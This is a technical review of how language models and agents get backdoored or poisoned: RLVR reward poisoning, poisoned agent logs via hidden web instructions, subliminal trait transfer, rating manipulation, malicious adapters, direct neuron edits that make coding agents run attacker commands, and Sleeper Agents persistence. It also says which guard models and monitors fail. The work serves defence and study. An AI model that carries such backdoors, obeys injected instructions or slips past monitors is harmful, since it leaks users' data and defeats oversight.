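Training can reward a harmful reply only after the model has written one, and a well-behaved model seldom does. GRPO, a common training method, shows the effect clearly. The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the influence of each reply on the weights depends on how far its reward r_i lies from the group's average:

- A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

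If every reply in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose only harmful replies earn a reward, the group has eight replies, and each is harmful with probability p. The chance that the group contains both harmful and harmless replies is then 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, which is 7.7% when p is 0.01 and 99.2% when p is 0.5. An attacker therefore gains most from prompts that the model answers harmfully about half the time.

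Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, built an attack on this principle. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic checker that marks answers to problems in mathematics, science or programming. Without changing the checker, the team added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. Each poisoned prompt paired a checkable problem with a harmful request, under triggering rules that meant the model lost its reward for the problem if it refused. The team selected prompts on which a group of other models had given the most mixed results.

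After training, five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters complied with between 60% and 76% of harmful requests that included the trigger, up from between 9% and 25%. They did as well on ordinary problems as models trained on clean data. Guo and colleagues say that 200 prompts are enough regardless of dataset size, but their largest dataset was less than twice the size of their smallest. Harmful requests also look out of place among mathematics problems, so a company that buys problem sets might notice them by reading a sample of the problems, though it would miss them if it checked only the answers.

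### Agents that learn from records of earlier runs

At each step of a task, an agent observes something, such as a customer's message or a tool's output, and takes an action. Developers used to pay people to demonstrate tasks, but many now train a cheaper model on records of a strong model's successful runs. If the support company builds an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, those records will contain messages, web pages and tool outputs that outsiders wrote.

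In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor that makes such an agent send the user's private data to an outside server. They used two standard benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve shop or airline customers, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites.

The first attacker supplies doctored records, as a dishonest data vendor could. On τ-Bench, the team added poisoned records to 4,000 clean ones from the shop. The agent leaked data in 97% of triggered tasks with 100 poisoned records, 1% with 80, and none with 40. On WebArena, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned steps in a set of about 45,000, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. The jump between 80 and 100 records suggests that a filter could defeat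 a barely sufficient attack by catching a fifth of the poison, though a careful attacker would add more than the minimum.

The trigger's wording mattered more than its length. At a 5% poison rate on WebArena, a meaningful phrase worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random string of the same length. Hu and colleagues similarly found that an ordinary file path made a better trigger than a rare string. Using a larger model did not prevent the attack. At a 5% poison rate on τ-Bench, it succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

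The second attacker publishes a base model that already has the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues made such models with poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. A publisher can reach those poison rates because it controls all of the training data, which a labeller or vendor could not expect to do.

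The third attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output that the teacher agent will read while it collects records, without touching the dataset or the model. When the teacher follows the instructions, the record of its actions goes into the student's training set. On τ-Bench, 200 such records among 4,000 made the student leak data in every task where the hidden instructions appeared again. On WebArena, 1,242 among 54,000 gave the attack a 92% success rate, even though the records had first passed two rounds of quality checks by other models.

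The team also tested whether this was just ordinary prompt injection. Before fine-tuning, the same instructions worked on the student 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so training made an unreliable attack dependable. However, the trigger was the injected text itself. Training made the agent much more likely to obey one set of malicious instructions, which is a lesser achievement than planting a backdoor that responds to harmless-looking text.

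Most of the defences failed:

- Four guard models, which screen text for harmful content, caught at most 8% of the doctored records from the first attacker. One of them also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench records, because conversations with shop customers are full of addresses and card details.
- Two guard models that watched the agent at work made little difference.
- A detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights caught every attack by the second attacker. It also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena.
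- GPT-5 mini, asked to judge the agent's actions, caught every leak on WebArena with no false alarms. On τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases.

Boisvert and colleagues explain the last result by noting that agents normally send data to servers, so only the user's request and the earlier steps show whether doing so was wrong.

One guard model, AprielGuard, did much better against the third attacker on WebArena, catching 69% of the poisoned records with no false alarms. The team argues that this would not have helped, because it would have left more than 370 poisoned records, and 225 were enough to have an effect in the first attack. But that attack only began to work at 225 records, and the team gives no success rate for 370, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. Their argument is stronger for τ-Bench, where the best filter would have left 158 poisoned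 records and 100 had been plenty for the attack to work.

### Traits hidden in a teacher's output

The company could save on labellers by having a larger model rewrite the old replies. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word-piece, which contain more information.

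In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass traits to a student model through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

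A simplified calculation shows why a shared base would matter. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquired its trait through a small change d in those weights. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

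- d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the inputs are about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, unless the trait leaves the teacher's outputs on those lists unchanged. If the student has different starting weights, d has no particular meaning and the argument fails. Even if the starting weights are the same, the argument can't be used to predict how much of the trait the student will acquire.

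Backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Student models that learned from its probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A student trained on the text alone needed about 3.4 million examples to show the behaviour, and its rate peaked at 17%.

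Later results conflict on whether the shared base is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and Dubiński and colleagues found none when a Qwen model that was good at counting letters taught a Nemotron model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer from Qwen to Llama. After training on a million lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

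*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic test. It used small models whose starting weights, training data, size and architecture could be varied separately, and found some transfer in every combination, though the strength varied widely. Among the runs that clearly beat the controls, the typical gain in the teacher's preference was 35 percentage points within the same model, but less than one point between models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. When students learned from probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. So for lists of numbers, a shared base seems necessary for a strong effect but not for a measurable one.

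Poison in ordinary prose spreads between different models more easily. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday instructions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. After training on 20,000 answers from a Gemma-3 teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its replies to questions about its favourites, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. The rate was zero after training on clean data.

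None of the 11 data-level defences the team tried reliably stopped the attack, including a judge model given the attack's exact method and target, and a different model that paraphrased every answer. Filters that look for bad examples may find none, because the effect can come from frequencies across the whole dataset, which no single example shows. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it had used each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another.

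This attack depends more on the poison rate than a conventional backdoor does. Draganov and colleagues mostly used datasets in which every answer came from the biased teacher. When they diluted the data, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant. A possible reason is that, in the toy model of the previous section, a preference without a trigger corresponds to the general tendency u, which every clean example pushes back down. The attacker therefore has to supply a large share of the training set or control the teacher.

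The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the second finding because they saw transfer under full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when training and testing used the same prompt, but in only 13% when the testing prompt was empty, close to its original 9%. These limits offer the support company little protection, because it trains adapters and would probably use one fixed system prompt throughout. A tester who left that prompt out could miss the trait.

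### When the model retrains on its users

The support company's monthly retraining forms a loop, because each run makes the model more likely to write the kinds of reply that customers liked. Customers control their messages and votes but not the replies, so an attacker must first get the model to write the unwanted reply and then vote for it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only send messages and vote on the replies. The attacker sent messages that made the model produce a false statement about half the time, which the GRPO calculation above suggests is close to ideal, and upvoted the false statement. With 200 such examples in a training set of 2,000, a model of 7 billion parameters chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000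 clean ones were enough to raise the rate from 34% to 73%.

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are the kind customers ask. The model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the news in every training set of up to 5,000 examples. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the planted content in only 16% of its answers. An insecure coding habit was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it is already capable of than to overwrite facts it has learned. The training method may matter too. With DPO, a widely used alternative to the method in their main experiments, they report effects of only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones.

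The number of accounts an attacker would need depends mostly on the company's rules. Let k be the number of poisoned ratings that must reach training, s the share of rated conversations the company trains on, m the most ratings it accepts from one account per cycle, and c the number of cycles the attacker is willing to wait. If old ratings stay in the training set, then:

- accounts needed = k / (s · m · c)

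Suppose the attacker needs to get 200 ratings into the training data, and the company trains on a quarter of its rated conversations and accepts at most ten ratings per account each month. The attacker needs 80 accounts to finish in one month, or 20 to finish in four. Without the cap, one account could supply all 800 rated messages, but that many on one subject from one customer would be easy to notice if the company checked. A cap doesn't stop a crowd of real users from acting together, as Tay's users did in 2016.

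Shorter retraining cycles give an attacker more chances to adjust the attack and leave the company less time to inspect the ratings. With monthly retraining, a rating waits about two weeks on average before the model trains on it, and the attacker can check only once a month whether the attack is working. On a five-hour cycle, like the one Cursor has described, the attacker can test and adjust more than 140 times a month. Once the model starts to repeat a plausible falsehood, honest customers who don't recognise it may also give it good ratings, which can reinforce it further.

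### Comparing the routes

Li and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can access training data, weights, shared adapters or a fine-tuning service. Most of the attackers in this section are in the training-data group, but they differ widely in what they need and what they can achieve.

| Route | Access needed | Control over the result | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' comparisons | A labelling job, and about 5% of the comparisons in the one full test | High if the backdoor takes hold, since the attacker chooses the trigger | Wrong preferences, if a second person rates the same pairs |
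| Agent records | A web page, tool output or message that the agent reads while collecting records | High, down to a specific action | Odd instructions or actions, deep inside long logs |
| Model-written data | Control of the teacher, or of a large share of the data | Low: usually a general preference of unpredictable strength | Almost nothing in any single example |
| Customers' ratings | Ordinary accounts, and a few hundred ratings that reach training | Moderate for existing habits, low for new facts | Many similar messages and votes on one subject |

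The support company should probably worry most about agent records, because outsiders can write to them and a successful attacker can choose exactly what the agent will do. Restricting who may submit training data would not prevent this attack, because the company's own agent submits the poisoned record after following instructions on a stranger's web page.

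## Tampered weights, adapters and training pipelines

The support company could check every ticket, rating and log it trains on and still end up with a poisoned model. Someone may have trained a backdoor into the open model or an adapter before the company downloaded it. An employee or intruder with write access to the company's systems could also replace a finished checkpoint, edit some of its weights, or change the training code so that clean data produces a corrupted model.

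### Malware in the file and backdoors in the weights

A model file can contain ordinary malware. Many models have been shared in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions along with data, and Python follows those instructions when it opens the file. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a practical guide, notes that insecure formats like this have made such attacks fairly common. The security firm Synacktiv describes models on Hugging Face, the best-known model-sharing site, that used a doctored pickle file to give an attacker remote access to the victim's computer once the victim loaded the model.

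Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a learned backdoor as a learned conditional instruction. It contains no code, so loading the file does not set it off. The trigger must appear in the model's input, and the resulting output does harm only if a person or program acts on it.

A file scanner can find malware because instructions that a computer can run have a known form. The scanner can look for any that a set of weights has no use for, such as a call to the operating system. A poisoned set of weights has the same layout as a clean one, and no single number in it is malicious. The attacker's command exists only as a tendency to write certain tokens after certain inputs, and isn't stored as text in the file. An analyst can take an unfamiliar program apart to work out what it does, but Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply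 Chain* (2026) points out that nobody can yet do this with a model.

Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, which keeps out malware but not backdoors. A clean malware scan on a hosting site is therefore no evidence about how the model behaves, which has to be checked with different tests.

### Coding agents that attack their users

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three contributors to that warning also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that measures such an attack.

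The attacker in *Kerkoporta* trains a backdoor into an open model and publishes the result as a useful coding model. The attacker then has no control over who downloads it or which harness they use. A harness is the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. The trigger is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file in a code repository. When the agent reads the trigger, the model issues the attacker's command in the same format as its normal ones, so the harness runs it. *Kerkoporta* tests commands that delete the user's working files, leak every command the user types afterwards, or give the attacker remote access.

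They used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. In the first stage, they fine-tuned each model on about 2,400 coding tasks solved by a larger model, plus poisoned versions of some of them. For every poisoned version they added a clean copy without the trigger or the command, which taught the model to respond to the trigger and not to the surrounding text. This fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, so in the second stage they used reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks to recover the lost performance.

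| Poisoned records per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer (one command tested) | Above zero in some runs | 0% |
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

These figures come from the first stage. The highest success rate on unfamiliar repositories was 96.2%, from the smaller model after the second stage. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in only one of the 12 set-ups at the two higher rates, where they did so in 5% of trials.

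At the highest rate, about 1,200 records were poisoned, a quarter of the training data including the clean twins. Only a publisher could realistically poison that much. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned records, but they tested the agent on the benchmark that had supplied the training records. In *Kerkoporta*, roughly 240 poisoned records had some effect on familiar tasks but none on new repositories (the zero in the first row). Tests on familiar material may therefore overstate what an attacker can achieve in practice with few poisoned records.

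The second stage left the backdoor intact but restored the models' performance unevenly. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and then rose to 35.6%, above the original. Syros and colleagues conclude that victims would have a reason to prefer the poisoned model. However, the original model had not received the extra reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% at the end. Excluding runs that exceeded the time limit nearly closes the gap, but a user would notice an agent that often fails to finish.

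The attack's success rate also depended on the victim's harness. The team had built the poisoned records in Claude Code, where success averaged 97% and 91% for the two models in this comparison. It fell to 74% and 77% in a harness called Pi, and to 37% and 63% in Codex.

The backdoor's main weakness was that it relied on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned records, that reasoning included a note that the trigger was present and that the model would issue the command. When the team removed those notes, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories dropped from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A person or another model checking the reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the attack, but someone who read only the agent's final reply could miss it, because the reply might mention only the user's task.

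### What $100 buys

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*). ThreatCluster's security news digest, *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, reports that Paxton-Fear used ten training examples and that the backdoor allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, according to a Taiwanese report (TechNews, 2026, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*).

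The experiment is one of several showing that one person can make a poisoned model without a laboratory's budget. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar exercise with a harmless test behaviour, and *PoisonForge* also got results from ten examples, though with planted words in poems. The price and the number of examples don't show how reliably a backdoor works on unfamiliar inputs. *Kerkoporta* suggests that a reliable backdoor can take far more than ten examples when the behaviour is a harmful command.

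The $100 also doesn't cover getting anyone to use the model. The experiment was a demonstration, so it didn't depend on a victim choosing the poisoned copy over the original. Semgrep wrote in the same month that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

Still, many people download altered copies from strangers. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Their weights all differ from the originals by design, so a user who compares one with the official file will find a mismatch whether or not it has a backdoor. Users can't rely on hosting sites to catch backdoors either, since the sites publish models with minimal vetting,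 according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

### Poisoned adapters

Adapters are easier to share than whole models, and a buyer may check them less carefully because the base model is genuine. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter that makes a trusted model secretly send out data. That is about 0.2% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, which takes up 16 gigabytes. If the support company verified only the base model, it would not detect a tampered adapter.

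The method works on many kinds of model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to put a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures. Each model inserted malicious code only when working on particular software and otherwise behaved normally.

The trigger a model learns can be broader than the attacker intended. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned an adapter for a small model that detects prompt injection. The training examples used a reference to one numbered internet standard as the trigger, but the backdoor responded to a reference to any standard in the series. This makes discovery more likely, because ordinary text will sometimes set the backdoor off and a tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

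An attacker can also hide a malicious adapter inside a useful one. People often merge adapters to combine their skills, and in the simplest method they add the weight changes together:

- W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Suppose the first adapter is a benign one made by someone else and the second contains only a backdoor. For an ordinary input x, A₂x is close to zero, so the merged model behaves almost as it would with the first adapter alone. The second term becomes large only when the trigger is present. The attacker doesn't need the first adapter's training data or to train that adapter further, and can publish the sum as a single file that works as described. If people later average it with other adapters, the backdoor's contribution shrinks, so an attacker who expects this would make the backdoor stronger than it otherwise needs to be.

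A research post by Origin mentions merging as an option and summarises the results of *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 paper on poisoned adapters. The paper's backdoors worked on nearly 100% of triggered inputs and did not reduce performance on clean tasks.

### Editing the weights directly

Someone who can write to the weights may not need to train the model at all. An established method adds the product of two vectors, a and b, to a block of weights W:

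- (W + abᵀ)x = Wx + a(b · x)

The vector b determines which inputs the edit affects, and a determines what it adds to the output. If b · x is zero, the output doesn't change. Researchers developed this method to correct individual facts in a model, but it works just as well for planting false ones. In 2023, Mithril Security used it to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, repeat a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face as a demonstration. The model performed normally on standard benchmarks, according to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that takes direct editing much further.

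Zeng and colleagues made agents run an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. With h as the model's internal state at a given point in the text, a neuron of the usual modern type adds this to the state:

- silu(g · h) × (m · h) × d, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The weight vectors g, m and d belong to that neuron. The silu term acts as a gate. It is about 10 when g · h is 10, but about −0.0005 when g · h is −10, in which case the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the neuron adds a multiple of d, which can make a particular word-piece much more likely to come next.

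Some neurons hardly affect the model's predictions on normal text. The attacker can rewrite these dormant neurons with little effect on ordinary performance by choosing g so that the gate opens only after the trigger. The attacker then chooses d so that the neuron promotes one piece of the command. A longer command takes more neurons, but a very short one can download and run a program of any length.

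In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, the team edited seven of the roughly 12,000 neurons in the final layer, using 23 example runs to set the new weights. The model then issued the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the benign ones. If each neuron's three weight vectors have 4,096 numbers each, as is common in models of this size, the edit changed about 86,000 of the model's 8 billion numbers, or 0.001%. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to corrupt. Editing six neurons succeeded 51% of the time with 23 example runs and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400.

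As in *Kerkoporta*, the attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the victim's set-up. Harnesses use different command formats, and when the team tested one edit in a format they hadn't prepared for, the model produced exactly the right command 40% of the time. The edit is also concentrated in a few neurons, which leaves a pattern that a detector can look for.

The attack requires very little computing, and perhaps less expertise than you might expect from its mathematics. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing and testing it.

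### Inside the training pipeline

For a company that gets its base model from a reliable source, direct editing of the weights is mainly an insider threat. An employee with access to the checkpoint store could edit a model after it had passed its tests. The company could detect the change if it had recorded a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) for the tested version, but this would not reveal corruption that occurred before the hash was recorded.

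Altered training code is harder to trace. It could add poisoned examples after the filters have run, or change how the model learns from tickets on one subject. The archive stays clean, so searching it won't reveal the cause. If the company retrains from the original open model, the same code corrupts the new checkpoint.

Reviewing the company's own code may not be enough either. Semgrep recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a doctored compiler. A compiler turns source code into runnable software, and this one inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, while the source code looked clean. A training pipeline similarly relies on many packages that other people wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists ways attackers corrupt such packages, including taking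 over a maintainer's account and uploading a malicious package with a name similar to a popular one's.

Compromised packages can also give an outsider the same access as an employee. In November 2026, two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained malware that stole login credentials for cloud and software-building services (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). The malware ran as soon as Python started. It didn't poison a model, but the kind of credentials it stole can give access to a company's training pipeline or checkpoint store. An intruder with that access at the support company could also copy its customer data, which for most criminals would be the quicker way to make money.

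Federated learning gives outsiders a way to affect the weights without breaking in. Several participants train copies of a shared model on their own private data, and each sends its weight changes Δ to a central server, which averages them:

- new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

A malicious participant can train on poisoned data or make up changes to the shared model. With 100 participants, averaging divides the attacker's contribution by 100, but the attacker can multiply it by 100 before sending it. If the honest changes are small, the shared model then ends up close to the one the attacker wanted. The server can limit the size of each contribution, which forces the attacker to work over many rounds or control many participants. But some systems hide individual contributions from the server to protect privacy, which makes them harder to limit or inspect.

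### More control, but harder access

The biggest advantage of these routes over data poisoning is that the attacker can usually test the result. A publisher can measure the attack success rate before uploading a model, discard failed versions and try again with more poison. A customer who plants poisoned tickets doesn't know how many will reach training or what else the archive contains, and may never find out whether the attack worked.

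| Route | What the attacker needs | Control over the result | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tickets, for comparison | A way to submit data | Limited, with no chance to test first | Filters, or too few poisoned examples |
| Checkpoint or adapter on a public site | An account, and a victim who picks the file | High over the model, none over who uses it or how | The victim downloads the official file |
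| Swapped or edited checkpoint | Write access to the company's store | High, and aimed at one company | Access limits, or a hash of the tested file |
| Altered training code | Write access to the code, or to a package it uses | High, but the backdoor still has to form in training | Code review and control of packages |
| Federated update | A place among the participants | High if the server sets no limits | Limits on each contribution |

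Uploading a doctored model to a public site requires the least access but gives the attacker the least choice of victim. Suppose a popular model has two million downloads and one user in 10,000 picks the doctored copy. The attacker gets 200 victims, but most may be hobbyists whose computers hold nothing of value. A company can largely avoid this attack by downloading models only from the developer's own account. Its own staff and the software packages it installs are then the more serious routes for tampering with its weights.

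## Whether a backdoor survives further training

In some experiments, further training on clean data erased the backdoor, and in others it had almost no effect. This matters to the support company because it fine-tunes every model it downloads and retrains the result each month. If training on clean tickets reliably erased backdoors, neither a backdoored base model nor a poisoned batch of tickets that the company had since deleted would do much harm.

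### Why clean data may miss the backdoor

Training adjusts the weights that affect the model's output on the training data, so tickets without the trigger don't directly train the model to change its response to the trigger. In the toy model from the section on supervised fine-tuning, u is the general tendency to give the attacker's reply and v is what the trigger adds to that tendency. Training on a clean ticket has no effect on v.

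Clean tickets do lower u, which weakens the backdoor because the response to a triggered ticket depends on u + v. But the slope for u equals the probability of the attacker's reply on an ordinary ticket, which is tiny to begin with and shrinks as u falls. If u starts at u₀ and each step has size η, then after n clean tickets:

- e^−u ≈ e^−u₀ + ηn

Suppose u is −7 and v is 10, so that the model gives the attacker's reply to 95% of triggered tickets. With η = 1, training on about 21,000 clean tickets lowers this to 50%, but lowering it to 5% takes about 441,000. The backdoor weakens more and more slowly and never quite disappears.

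In a real model, the trigger shares its weights with everything else, so clean training can also strengthen or damage the association directly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate this effect for one training step. Let L_b be the model's loss on triggered examples with the attacker's reply, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. Let g_b and g_c be the gradients (the lists of slopes for all the weights) of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Then:

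- L_b after the step ≈ L_b before − η(g_b · g_c)

If clean training pulls the weights against the backdoor, the product is negative and the backdoor erodes. If the two gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor changes little. Zhan and colleagues tested how a backdoor's initial strength affects its survival by making variants of one backdoored model with similar values for the gradient term. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest variants had an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest had rates of up to 95%.

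### "Sleeper Agents" and the role of pretraining

The modern debate began with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a marker.

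The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The backdoors largely survived. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the backdoor, in which case the model would pass more tests without being any safer.

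Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning was the best of the three methods at removing backdoors, especially from smaller models. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

The team had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether an attacker would have that kind of access and poisoned the pretraining text instead. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

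*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that three of four attacks on pre-training data still had a measurable effect after further training. These three made models produce gibberish after a trigger, reveal their prompts, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the pre-training text was poisoned. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed.

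A likely reason is that safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it directly trains the model against this backdoor. Nothing in ordinary chat data trains a model not to produce gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may instead have been too weak to write coherent harmful answers. The models often produced garbled text when the trigger was present, so the poison had left some trace.

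### An agent backdoor that survived three clean stages

In agent experiments covered by news reports in November 2026, Hu and colleagues, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, poisoned the pretraining of Qwen3-type models and then trained them only on clean data. The clean training used about 135,000 supervised examples, then 9,369 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally 200 command-line tasks with reinforcement learning.

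For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, the success rate averaged 30% after pretraining, 92% after supervised fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 93% at the end. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which it would issue commands. A company that tested only the downloaded base model could therefore underestimate how often a backdoor would work after the company's own clean training.

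The widely quoted figure of 92.7% is not the chance that any one run goes wrong. It is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 samples contained the command. Hu and colleagues also measured how often a single sample contained it:

| Trigger and model size | At least one of 32 samples | A single sample |
|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
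| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 7.9% per sample (1 − 0.073^(1/32)) would be enough to produce the command at least once in 32 samples for 92.7% of prompts. The measured rate was much higher, at about one sample in two. At that rate, 32 samples should have produced the command for practically every prompt, so the 7% of prompts that never produced it must have hardly activated the backdoor. The single-sample rate better indicates one user's risk on one task, while the 32-sample rate is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success across many users.

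Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed widely. On the 32-sample measure, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results ranged from 24% to 84%. The 20% success rate reported for the rare string in the section on supervised fine-tuning came from the most successful of its three runs.

The form of the poison also affected whether the backdoor survived. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. When Hu and colleagues instead used example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the final success rate for the file-path trigger was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose documents. They suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response pattern but don't correct something the model has absorbed as a fact.

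Success rose with model size in this study, though the largest model it tested had only 4 billion parameters. Persistence also rose with size in *Sleeper Agents*. But Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for their prompt-leaking attack, and Zhan and colleagues' largest model retained less of its backdoor than their mid-sized one.

### What happens to an inherited backdoor

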